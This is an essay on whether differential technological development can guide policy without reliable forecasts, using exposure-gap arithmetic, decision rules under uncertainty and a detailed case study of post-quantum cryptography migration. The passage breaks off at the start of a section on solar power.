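# Differential technological development under deep uncertainty: how far it can do without accurate forecasts

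## Differential technological development and the claim made for it

Differential technological development (DTD) is a strategy in which governments, research funders or companies try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that those that reduce a risk come before the risk itself. For instance, they might pay for better vaccines before cheap gene synthesis puts dangerous viruses within more people's reach. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strategy in 2002, and its advocates now recommend it above all for synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI), two fields whose future nobody can forecast with much confidence. DTD is attractive partly because planners seem to need to know only whether a technology raises or lowers a risk, not by how much or when.

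### From bans to the order of arrival

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) is about dangers that could end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. Bostrom came to DTD because he doubted that bans could stop dangerous technologies. He argued that if a technology is feasible and promises large profits, probably nobody can stop its development, at least in a world of many independent powers with limited surveillance, and when the technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories. How much this matters depends on the technology, since a regulation that some firms evade may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach involving self-replicating nanobots could end humanity.

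What people can affect, on his account, is how fast various technologies develop and perhaps in what sequence. So he proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", especially beneficial technologies that lessen the hazards of others. In biology this meant vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics early, and biological weapons as late as possible. (His list of things to hurry along also included superintelligence.)

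Seventeen years later, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) restated the idea as a principle of slowing down dangerous and harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or from other technologies. He also extended it to events short of extinction, down to the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Both versions offer little strategic guidance on what to speed up, because a technology can be beneficial without protecting anyone. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* uses a narrower definition, which he shares with several co-authors: "leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". Under this definition, developing a better battery counts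 as DTD only if the battery makes some other technology less dangerous or replaces it.

The doubt about bans rests on what Bostrom calls the technology completion conjecture. As Sandberg reports it, the conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. For example, Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it. Sandberg does not take the conjecture literally, because there will never be enough matter or time to build every possible machine. He takes it to mean that an advanced civilization will be able to reach any significant capability that someone in it wants.

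One of his reasons is statistical. Suppose many well-meaning groups each judge separately whether to release a risky invention, and any one of them can release it alone. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that one of them misjudges and releases it. Similarly, a protective technology is more likely to be funded when there are more potential funders, because it may need only one willing funder.

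The history of bans supports the conjecture in part. None of the bans Sandberg lists was completely effective, but he finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides on the ban and enforces it. Hardly anyone wants human reproductive cloning, and most countries have banned it with little trouble. A 1995 United Nations protocol prohibited blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. The American attempt to contain strong encryption in the 1990s largely failed because code is easy to carry across borders.

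Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom gives up on bans too quickly. Locks are worth fitting even though they don't stop a determined burglar, and public opposition seems to have delayed or stopped some kinds of nuclear technology by making them so expensive to develop. This is a fair point, but it doesn't weaken the case for DTD, because Bostrom's conjecture doesn't specify when a technology will be developed. A ban that fails after twenty years has still delayed the dangerous technology by twenty years, and such delay is half of what DTD recommends.

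Even if every technology eventually arrives, Bostrom points out, the order still matters because it affects the time between the arrival of a danger and the arrival of protection against it, which might be called the exposure gap. There is no gap if protection comes first, and if it can't, a shorter gap means less time relying on luck and makeshift measures. Sandberg gives the example of vaccines, which did not have to come after long ocean voyages. If they had come before, the New World could have escaped its great epidemics. But reordering only provides more time. Bostrom grants that DTD alone is no solution where protection is far harder to build than the weapon, or where attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances.

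### Three kinds of protective technology

A protective technology is one that reduces a risk created by another technology. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds, and Sandberg, a co-author, gives familiar examples.

- A *safety technology* modifies the risky technology itself to make it less harmful. Carbon capture equipment on a coal-fired power station leaves the station burning coal but cuts what it emits.
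- A *defensive technology* reduces the harm and leaves the risky technology as it was. A seat belt does nothing to the speed or weight of a car, and the passenger is likelier to survive the crash.
- A *substitute technology* gives the same benefit at lower risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuel.

The boundaries between safety technologies, defences and substitutes are not sharp. Sandberg groups crumple zones with seat belts, though a crumple zone is a change to the car. Still, a planner needs to know different things for each kind. Backing a safety technology requires understanding the dangerous technology well enough to alter it, while backing a defence may require understanding only the harm. A substitute is a new technology, and somebody has to foresee its effects too.

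The order of development also matters within a single machine. In the 1960s American engineers began to fit nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use. The armed forces resented them, installation lagged for years, and according to one account that Sandberg cites, the codes may have been set to all zeros. He concludes, as security engineers do, that protection works better when designers build it in than when they add it later.

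### Risk, deep uncertainty and the Collingridge dilemma

Decision theorists distinguish risk from deep uncertainty. A decision-maker faces risk when she can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability that informed people would accept, as a life insurer can. She faces deep uncertainty when there are no agreed probabilities or the list of outcomes is incomplete.

Uncertainty can be mistaken for risk. Bostrom recounts the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which American scientists exploded an early thermonuclear bomb that used lithium fuel. They had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15, and the fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would add to the explosion, but the other contributed even more energy. Their range looked like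 a statement of risk, but the actual yield fell outside it.

AI is a case of deep uncertainty on both counts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, and its median superforecaster, a forecaster with an exceptional record, in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and they use a demanding definition of AGI as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI successor would be built without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's report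 of May 2026, *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* These forecasts are of different events, so the gap between 2028 and 2050 overstates how far the forecasters disagree. But it also means that the field has not settled which event to forecast, let alone its probability. Even if forecasters agreed on a date, nobody could work out from it how much harm to expect.

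New technologies also pose a problem of timing, known as the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described it in 1980, and Genus and Stirling revisit it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". Collingridge's remedies rely less on foresight than on making mistakes easy to correct. He advised societies to keep several technical options open, and to prefer many small units of production to a few huge ones that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure.

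DTD faces the dilemma because it is best applied early, while the order in which technologies arrive is still open, and that is when people know least about them. An advocate of DTD can reply that people mostly lack detail at that stage, and may know the direction of an effect long before they know the rest. Collingridge left some room for this reply. Genus and Stirling read him as suggesting that knowledge of a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid the big mistakes, and people can have that knowledge before they know how the particular technology will operate.

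### The argument in steps

The case for using DTD in uncertain fields then runs as follows.

1. In fields such as AI, nobody can reliably forecast the size of a technology's effects or the date at which they will come.
2. People can sometimes tell the direction of those effects in advance.
3. To choose which technologies should come first, a planner needs only directions.
4. So DTD can guide action where forecasts of size and date fail, and it suits uncertain fields better than strategies that depend on such forecasts.

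The first premise is the least controversial. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* concedes that the probability of existential risks is often hard to assess, and the forecasts for AI show that dates are hard to predict too. The argument depends mainly on the other two premises.

The claim for differential technological development seems to hold in at least one case. Sandberg explains that a fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, which would be bad for anyone with a secret. Cryptographers are designing codes that a quantum computer cannot break, and the American National Security Agency and Google, among others, are racing to put them in place first. People can see that the new codes should come first without knowing what year such a computer will exist or estimating the damage, as long as they expect it to be large.

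The example is unusually simple, though. The new codes have one job, which is to undo the threat directly, and they do not help anyone build a quantum computer. They are also useful enough in themselves that few people would object to paying for them. If any of these features is missing, the third premise starts to look doubtful. If protection is expensive, a planner will want to know how much protection the money buys. If work on protection also brings the danger forward, she will want to know which effect is larger. Any formal version of the argument has to say when such questions of size can be left open.

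### Telling the direction in advance

The second premise has its own difficulty, because judging a direction also requires a forecast. Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that to be of practical use the strategy "requires the ability to anticipate or identify impacts", along with the ability to change the timing of technologies. They find both "sometimes viable". The journal version, Sandbrink's *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the strategy but keeps the same requirement.

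Bostrom made a similar concession. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, for beneficial technologies, but one may be black, for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If the colour of every ball comes as a complete surprise, DTD "doesn't really make sense", because there is nothing to go on. To make room for the strategy, he has to suppose that the balls differ in texture and that texture is correlated with colour, which gives a clue before the draw. DTD therefore cannot work under total ignorance, and the claim that it works under deep uncertainty needs qualifying. It works, if at all, where people know almost nothing except whether a technology would be beneficial or harmful. The argument depends on whether such cases are common and whether AI is one of them. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*,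 responds to Bostrom by proposing a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangers lie. A planner with such a map could use DTD with confidence, but much of the knowledge it would contain seems to be missing.

People have a worryingly poor record of guessing the direction of a technology's effects. When asked whether the machine gun would make war more terrible, its inventor, Hiram Maxim, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg, who tells both stories, asks what hope anyone else has if Cold War censors could miss that, but he argues that judgement, though it often fails, does not always fail. He thinks it is fairly obvious,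 for example, that solar power is roughly good and that a new, long-lived environmental toxin is roughly bad.

He names three conditions that make it easier to judge a direction in advance. The first is that the risk comes from a defining feature of the technology. Long before anybody built a nuclear weapon, physicists could foresee that it would be more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. The risk of research that makes dangerous viruses more transmissible is likewise clear from its description. The second is gradual improvement, which lets people extrapolate from earlier versions. Language models, for example, were bound to make new kinds of scam possible once their existing abilities grew. The third is slow or controlled diffusion, which gives people time to watch the effects and respond, as they did with cars.

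These conditions are sensible, but two of them fit poorly with the argument for DTD. If a technology improves along a smooth trend, people can extrapolate its misuse from that trend, as Sandberg notes, so they can say something about size and date as well as direction. If a technology spreads slowly, people can measure it as it spreads. In both cases the direction is easier to see because the uncertainty is less deep. Only the first condition, that the danger is inherent in the technology, could let people know the direction without forecasting size or date. If that is right, DTD can do without forecasts in fewer cases than Sandberg's list at first suggests.

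Sandberg warns that DTD works best when a protective technology acts directly on the problem, and less well when its effects come through several steps or when the technology is general-purpose, meaning that people can use it almost anywhere. General-purpose technologies are unpredictable and tend to do good and harm in a complicated mixture. AI is about as general-purpose as a technology can be, which is a difficulty for DTD because AI is one of the fields for which people most often recommend it. Yet Sandberg calls the DTD approach to AI "very clear", which is to develop the methods for making powerful AI safe before powerful AI itself. The two views are compatible because it may be impossible to tell in advance whether AI overall will do more good than harm, but much easier to tell whether a method for keeping AI systems under control will, provided that the method does not also make the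 systems more powerful.

Nielsen wonders whether DTD is well enough defined to be a useful category, which is a deeper objection than the difficulty of forecasting. He reports that well-informed, thoughtful people disagree about which technologies are protective, and that each side tends to find its own answer obvious. Some tell him that brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine, are plainly defensive because they would help people keep up with future AI. Others say they are plainly dangerous because they would help companies or governments dominate individuals. Bostrom lists some forms of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, among the things not to develop. Others see geoengineering as part of the defence against climate change, though Alan Robock, an expert on stratospheric aerosols, has warned that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon. *Existential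 Risks* counted surveillance as a way to reduce risk, while Nielsen expects it by default to increase risk. Even vaccines can help an attacker who denies them to the other side.

Some of these disputes shrink once the parties specify which risk they mean. People who call brain-computer interfaces defensive are thinking of rogue AI, while those who call them dangerous are thinking of tyranny. Both could be right, and the definition by Sandbrink and colleagues allows for that because it ties the strategy to a specific risk. But DTD defined this way doesn't assess a technology's overall effect across risks, which funders usually have to consider. Specifying the risk also doesn't settle every dispute. Nielsen cites the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack and shields against nuclear missiles, where the parties all mean the risk of nuclear war but still disagree about whether the technology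 raises or lowers it.

Sandberg is more hopeful. He says people often disagree about whether a technology is good or bad on balance, but less often about what would make it safer. This contradicts Nielsen, and neither man counts cases to settle the disagreement. Both may be describing what they have seen. Sandberg may be thinking of measures such as seat belts and the screening of DNA orders, and Nielsen of inventions whose uses depend on who holds them.

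Nielsen accepts that the answer is often reasonably clear for current technologies, and he gives aircraft safety engineering and flame-retardant building materials as plain examples of DTD. The second example is less plain, because asbestos was a flame-retardant building material. He sees the difficulty in the long run, which is what people invoke DTD to think about. He does not reject the strategy, but he wants people to re-examine regularly whether a line of work still counts as protective, using independent assessments from diverse sources and perhaps prediction markets. He also wants more detailed histories of technologies whose consequences, good or bad, were surprising.

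## What the strategy has to know, and what it can do without

The third premise of the argument for DTD is that a planner who knows the direction of each technology's effect knows enough to choose which should come first. Simple arithmetic shows that this is true when speeding up protection takes no resources and has no other effects. Each departure from those conditions requires some of the forecasting that DTD was supposed to avoid.

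### The exposure-gap model

Suppose a danger arrives at an unknown time T, and protection against it arrives at time D. If the danger comes first, people live with it unprotected for D − T years and suffer harm h each year, measured in lives, money or whatever else the planner cares about. The total harm is h × max(0, D − T), which is zero if protection comes first.

Now suppose the planner brings protection forward by d years. The loss becomes h × max(0, D − d − T), and subtracting this from the earlier loss gives what she has saved:

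saving = h × min(d, max(0, D − T))

Suppose protection is due in 2040 and she can bring it forward to 2037. If the danger arrives in 2030, she cuts ten years of exposure to seven and saves 3h. If it arrives in 2038, she closes a two-year gap and saves 2h. If it arrives in 2045, she saves nothing, because protection would have been in time anyway. The saving is never negative, so she can be wrong about the arrival date T by decades, and about h by a factor of a thousand, without making anything worse. She also doesn't need to know the protection date D, because the result holds for every pair of dates.

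It also holds if the danger does all its harm at the moment it arrives. The planner then prevents all the harm if T falls within the years she gained, and none otherwise. This is less favorable to her than the year-by-year version if the gained period is short, but she still can't end up worse off.

Delaying the danger by d years shrinks the gap by the same amount, so the formula for the saving is identical. But delaying a dangerous technology also delays its benefits, and that loss occurs even when protection would have come in time. This makes speeding up protection the easier half of DTD to defend without forecasts, and perhaps the easier half politically. Sandberg observes that a threat to a field's funding usually meets strong resistance, while new money for desirable technologies generates excitement.

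The result rests on four assumptions, and they fail in different ways.

- *Protection works.* If it prevents only part of the harm, the saving shrinks but stays above zero. It can fall below zero if people trust the new protection, give up the old one, and then find that the new one fails.
- *Protection has no harmful side effect.* A side effect does its damage whether or not the danger ever comes, so the planner has to subtract it from a saving that may turn out to be nothing.
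- *Work on protection doesn't change T.* If it brings the danger forward by a years, as capability spillover can in AI research, the gap shrinks by only d − a, and it widens if a is larger than d.
- *Nobody responds.* An opponent who answers a shield by building more weapons raises h.

When there is a side effect, a spillover or a response, the planner has to weigh one quantity against another. The direction of the overall effect depends on the size of each, so she can't tell whether it is positive without some idea of how large they are.

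### Where forecasts return

The formula also leaves out the cost of the speed-up. If the planner pays c, she is worse off by c whenever protection would have been on time anyway, so she now has to consider how likely that is.

Each moment of protection she gains helps only if the danger is already there, so her expected saving is h × d multiplied by the average chance, over the years gained, that the danger has already arrived. She doesn't need to know what the danger does before or after those years.

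Let h be 100 and d be one year. If protection has a 20 per cent chance of arriving at least a year late, the speed-up is worth at least 20, since it saves the full 100 in those cases and shorter delays can only add to the total. If the chance is 2 per cent, the guaranteed minimum is 2. A cost of 10 is justified in the first case and might be in the second, because protection could also be a few months late. For example, a further 16 per cent chance of a six-month delay would add 8, bringing the total to 10. But the planner would have to know about that chance, and she can't learn it from the fact that the technology is protective, which she knows equally well in both cases.

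This is still much less than a forecast of when the danger will arrive. With a cost of 10, the project breaks even when the average chance over the gained year is 10 per cent. Forecasters who put that chance at 15, 40 and 90 per cent should therefore all support the project, despite their disagreement. At a cost of 1 the threshold falls to 1 per cent, and a planner should reject the project only if she is very confident of having time to spare. So DTD tolerates bad forecasts best when the cost of protection is low and the danger is grave, but no better than any other strategy when the threshold falls in the middle of the range of expert opinion.

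Choosing between projects is harder. Suppose a funder can afford either the speed-up just described, worth 20, or one against a different danger that would cause harm of 1,000 a year. The second project gains only six months, and the chance that the danger will have arrived averages 2 per cent over that period, so the project is worth 10. If the annual harm is really 3,000, it is worth 30 and is the better choice. Both projects reduce risk and cost the same, but a threefold error in the estimate of annual harm, which nobody can measure well, changes which one the funder should choose.

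Comparisons are easier when two projects address the same danger at the same price. If one gains two years and the other gains one, the first is at least as good whatever T turns out to be. Rough estimates are also enough when the gap between projects is wide, since an error of a factor of ten can't reverse a ranking in which one project is worth a hundred times the other. But funders choosing among vaccines, cybersecurity and AI safety may not find a gap that wide.

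### When the direction is uncertain too

So far the planner has known that the technology helps. Suppose instead that it helps by b with probability p, harms by l otherwise, and costs c either way. Her expected gain is p × b − (1 − p) × l − c. This is positive only when

p > (l + c) / (b + l)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. With b = 10, l = 10 and c = 1, it is 11/20, or 0.55, so she should back the technology if she is more than 55 per cent sure that it helps. If the possible harm is 30 instead of 10, the break-even probability rises to 31/40, or 0.775. Someone who is 70 per cent sure that the technology is protective expects to gain 3 in the first case and to lose 3 in the second, even though she is equally confident in both.

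If a planner has any real doubt about the direction of a technology's effect, thinking it is "probably protective" is therefore not enough reason to back it. She also needs to compare the harm if she is wrong with the benefit if she is right. She doesn't need absolute sizes, because multiplying b, l and c by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged. People may be able to judge that a mistake would be about three times as bad as a success would be good even when they can't put a figure on either. Nor does she need an exact value for p if the whole range of plausible values lies on one side of the threshold.

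### Choosing without probabilities

Decision theorists have rules for people who can't give probabilities, and each rule requires them to know something else instead.

The least demanding rule is dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible situation and better in at least one. To apply the rule, the planner has to list the situations and judge which option does better in each, but she doesn't need to know how likely each situation is or how much better the option does. The exposure-gap formula shows that speeding up protection at no cost dominates doing nothing. The third premise amounts to a claim that choices about the order of technologies have a dominant option. A speed-up that costs even a little doesn't dominate, because the money is wasted if the danger comes late, unless the protection has other uses that repay the cost in every situation. Sandberg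 makes a similar point about better vaccines and better detection of biological hazards, which he considers valuable in any case.

Minimax regret applies where neither option dominates. The planner works out how far each option falls short of the best choice in hindsight in each situation, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Take the speed-up that costs 10 and saves 100 if protection would have been a year late. If she pays for it and the danger comes late, her regret is 10. If she doesn't pay and the danger comes early, her regret is 90, the 100 she would have saved minus the 10 she would have spent. She therefore pays, because that limits her largest regret to 10.

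She reached this answer without a forecast, but minimax regret would give the same answer even if the chance of the danger coming early were one in a million. With two options and two situations, the rule always leads to the same choice as assuming that the situations are equally likely. That assumption may be sensible under complete ignorance, but people who invoke DTD are seldom completely ignorant, and one half is a very high probability to assign to a remote danger.

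The rule's choice also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose doing nothing loses nothing if the danger comes late and 100 if it comes early, while a protective programme loses 30 either way. The largest regret is 70 for doing nothing and 30 for the programme, so the planner chooses the programme. Now add a reckless scheme that would gain 50 if the danger comes late and lose 200 if it comes early. The largest regret for the programme rises to 80, because if the danger comes late the programme loses 30 when the scheme would have gained 50. The largest regret for doing nothing stays at 70. The planner should therefore switch to doing nothing, although nobody would choose the reckless scheme. This is awkward in a rule meant for policy, where other people can add options to the list.

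Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed a more elaborate method, robust decision making, for problems where experts can build models but can't agree on what numbers to put into them. An analyst runs a proposed plan through a model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with a different combination of plausible values, and looks for what the bad runs have in common. The speed-up costing 10 fails if the danger arrives after protection would have come anyway, or if a year of exposure causes a loss of less than 10. She then revises the plan to address these weak points and tests it again. For instance, she might spend 2 now on design and keep the other 8 until some warning sign appears. That reduces the loss from 10 to 2 if the danger stays remote, provided that the warning comes early enough to act on.

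The aim is a plan that performs acceptably in most futures, even if it is not the best plan in any of them. The analyst needs no probabilities at the start, though she may end by asking for a break-even probability again, this time how likely the bad futures would have to be before another plan became preferable. She does need a model with the right relationships in it, input ranges wide enough to include the true values, and a standard for what counts as acceptable. The physicists at Castle Bravo lacked a model with the right relationships, and running theirs many times with different inputs would not have corrected it.

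### Encryption and Mosca's inequality

Quantum-resistant encryption, Sandberg's clear example of DTD, comes as close to dominance as a real case is likely to. Most secure communication begins with public-key cryptography, which lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret key or check each other's signatures. The common systems rely on calculations that ordinary computers can't reverse in any reasonable time. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring a very large number, and elliptic-curve systems depend on a related problem, the discrete logarithm. A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could solve both. The ciphers that scramble the message itself are in much less danger, so only part of the world's cryptography needs replacing.

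The case also meets two conditions that Sandberg takes from work on when technological fixes succeed. First, people can judge the result by a fairly uncontroversial criterion, which is whether anyone can find a practical attack. Second, the work improves an existing technical core, since the new methods run on ordinary computers and fit into current protocols.

An attacker can, however, copy encrypted messages today, store them, and read them once a suitable machine exists. This practice, known as "harvest now, decrypt later", means the harm can begin before the machine arrives. For this reason, Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems guarding long-term secrets should migrate even sooner than others. DigiCert (2019), a seller of digital certificates, calls Mosca's inequality the best-known equation for deciding when to start. In it, X is the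 number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years migration takes, and Z is the number of years until a code-breaking quantum computer arrives. If X + Y is greater than Z, some data will become readable while it should still be secret.

Suppose an organisation's data must stay secret for 10 years and migration takes 8. The organisation sends its last message under the old system in year 8, and that message must stay secret until year 18. If the machine arrives in year 12, it exposes everything sent since year 2, which is six years' worth of messages. If the organisation finishes migrating in year 6 instead, the machine exposes only four years' worth. If the machine arrives in year 17, finishing early protects one year's worth of messages, and if it arrives in year 20, finishing early protects none. This is the exposure-gap formula again, with 18 in place of D and Z in place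 of T. Finishing two years sooner helps if the machine arrives before year 18 and does no harm if it arrives later.

### How much the arrival date matters

For an organisation starting at the end of 2026, the period in which finishing early helps ends with year 18, in 2044. Almost all the published estimates of when the machine will arrive fall before then. According to National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue*, many experts expect the machine in the 2030s, though Google and some others in the industry think 2029 is possible. Project Eleven (2026), a company that sells protection against quantum attacks and so has an interest in the answer, gives 2033 as its baseline, with scenarios at 2030 and 2042. Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* puts mainstream estimates at five to twenty years, and only the last two years or so of that range fall after 2044. The organisation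 can therefore ignore the disagreement among these forecasts, even though they differ by well over a decade.

Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* quotes Mosca's April 2015 estimate that quantum computers had a one-in-seven chance of breaking some fundamental public-key system by 2026, and a one-in-two chance by 2031. No machine has done it yet. That doesn't refute a one-in-seven forecast or count against his advice to migrate, because the advice never depended on a machine arriving by 2026.

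Estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break common encryption have fallen quickly. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) compares the published figures. An earlier estimate for breaking RSA with a 2,048-bit key was about 20 million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, running for eight hours. In 2025 Craig Gidney lowered this to under one million qubits running for less than a week. In March 2026 Babbush and colleagues estimated that fewer than half a million could break a common elliptic-curve system in minutes. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (October 2026) estimates that 22,593 qubits of a different kind could break RSA in 3.14 days.

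These figures don't form a single trend, because the lower ones often assume hardware that is harder to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) discusses a design called Pinnacle, which would take nearly a month to break RSA with fewer than 100,000 qubits. Pinnacle needs far more connections between qubits than the usual designs. According to the paper, a more conventional machine with half a million qubits is better understood and probably easier to build. Current devices have between a few hundred and a few thousand qubits and make too many errors for this kind of calculation. Even so, the requirement has fallen far enough that a planner who relied on the older estimate would have thought she had much more time.

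The standards were ready before the danger, as DTD recommends. In August 2024 the American standards agency, NIST, published ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the timetable that NIST finalized in October 2026. NIST will deprecate the old public-key methods after 2030, leaving data owners to use them at their own risk, and disallow them after 2035. The most sensitive federal systems must adopt the new methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a separate rule for national security systems requires quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases from 1 January 2027.

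Other governments have chosen similar dates. Under British guidance issued in 2025, large organisations should have a plan by 2028, complete the most urgent upgrades by 2031 and finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Sets 2035 Deadline for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*. Mondaq's *Preparing For Post-quantum Encryption* reports that the European Union wants member states to begin by the end of 2026 and to move critical infrastructure by 2030. Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft have set themselves a deadline of 2029.

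Several of these dates are earlier than the ones they replaced, which is evidence against the strong form of the third premise. The direction of the effect was as clear in 2015 as it is now, so if direction were enough to plan with, a smaller estimate of the machine required would not have been a reason to hurry. The decision to migrate didn't depend on the forecasts, but they seem to have affected how fast to migrate, and so how much disruption to accept.

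Forecasts of the date hardly matter for secrets, but they matter more for signatures. A forger needs a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery, so X is close to zero for many signatures. If an eight-year migration starts at the end of 2026, finishing it two years sooner helps protect these signatures only if the machine arrives before the end of 2034. Project Eleven's baseline puts the arrival just before that date and its late scenario puts it eight years after, so the planner has to take a view on when the machine will arrive. Signatures also cost more to migrate. Żarski and colleagues conclude that organisations can migrate key exchange now at little cost, while authentication, for which signatures are the main tool, and low-bandwidth radio links remain difficult. Signatures therefore combine higher costs with greater dependence on the date, which is roughly the worst combination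 for a strategy meant to work without forecasts.

Long-lived equipment is an exception, because the keys a device uses to check its own software are often hard to change after it leaves the factory. If a device bought in 2027 stays in service for twenty years, its owner is in the same position as the organisation with long-lived secrets, and almost every forecast supports the same decision.

### The price of moving early

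Early migration takes money and work even when its direction is clear. Organisations have to find every place where they use the old methods, wait for suppliers to update their products, and sometimes replace hardware. The estimates in the market reports that Żarski and colleagues collected range from 2.8 billion dollars by 2030 to 20.5 billion by 2033, because their definitions of the market differ. These estimates cover only sales, so they leave out much of the labour inside the organisations doing the work. The British government spread its programme over ten years partly to avoid the security gaps that rushed work creates.

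Waiting is expensive too. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the National Security Agency's warning that equipment bought without the new protection may later "require costly hardware replacement". NIST notes that past changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years, so the eight years in the example may be optimistic. If migration takes fifteen, the period in which finishing sooner helps extends to 2051. Unless quantum computers never arrive, the organisation will have to pay for migration eventually, so moving early adds only the extra cost of doing it sooner. Moving early therefore comes close to dominating waiting, but falls short because a firm may have to replace working equipment ahead of schedule.

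The new codes don't bring the danger forward, but research that shows how urgent they are can. A better estimate of the machine needed to break a code is usually also a better method of breaking it. Babbush and colleagues kept their circuits secret and instead published a mathematical proof of their properties. But other researchers openly published a construction with similar computing requirements in June 2026. By late July, contributors to a public competition had produced a version of that construction's central step that scored more than 50 per cent better than the reference design, though the two used different accounting conventions.

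### When the protection has a flaw

The assumption that protection works has proved less reliable. Cryptographers can't prove that the new codes are secure. The codes rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, and sometimes someone finds a way. SIKE was a candidate for quantum-resistant key exchange until 2022, when researchers found an attack that ran on ordinary computers. Moving early would have harmed an organisation that replaced its elliptic-curve system with SIKE alone, because a current computer could break SIKE, while breaking the old system required a sufficiently powerful quantum computer, which didn't exist. In July 2026 the designers of HAWK, a signature scheme that had passed two rounds of NIST's evaluation, withdrew it after a published attack greatly weakened it.

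At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the standards now in use, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the company found the results with unreleased AI models. One paper gives a quantum method for attacking some lattice problems that becomes faster than earlier methods as the problems grow very large, but is far slower than existing attacks at the key sizes in use. Anthropic still counts the two standards among the strongest public-key algorithms available, though it is less confident than before that they will last.

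The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, assessed the method on the day of publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. For comparison, the best classical attack on RSA with a 2,048-bit key needs about 2 to the power of 112 operations, which is already out of reach. The panel expects improvements to the new method but doesn't know whether they will ever threaten a system in practical use.

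Even so, CIRG recommends continuing the migration, and its argument doesn't depend on forecasting those improvements. A quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires, so an organisation that delays because the new systems might be weak keeps using ones known to be weaker against the same machine. This comparison would no longer hold if somebody found an attack on the new systems that ran on an ordinary computer, as happened with SIKE. Anthropic reported no improvement of that kind against any mainstream lattice system.

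CIRG also encourages organisations to use hybrids, which combine codes based on different mathematics, and to build systems in which they can replace any one code quickly. A properly built hybrid of an old code and a new one can only fail if both fail, so it is no easier to attack than the old code alone, even if the new one turns out to be worthless. This restores the exposure-gap model's result that moving early can't make security worse, although hybrids need some extra computing and their complexity adds a risk of mistakes. Quick replacement applies Collingridge's advice to cryptography. It costs more at the start, but it is worth the money because nobody can say which of today's codes will fail.

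## Solar power: the forecasts failed and the direction held

Solar power is a harder case for DTD than encryption. It is a substitute technology, so it reduces the risk from fossil fuels only if people use it instead of burning them. For most of its history, it was far too expensive for that, and governments spent decades paying to make it cheaper. The policy worked even though influential energy models were badly wrong about solar's price and spread for much of that time.

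### How public money made panels cheap

Photovoltaic panels turn sunlight directly into electricity. They were first used commercially in 1958, and early customers included space programmes, which would pay almost any price for power in orbit. After the 1973 oil crisis, the American and Japanese governments funded research into panels for use on the ground. Sandberg suggests that the original worry may have been fossil fuels running out, with pollution and climate change becoming strong motives later.

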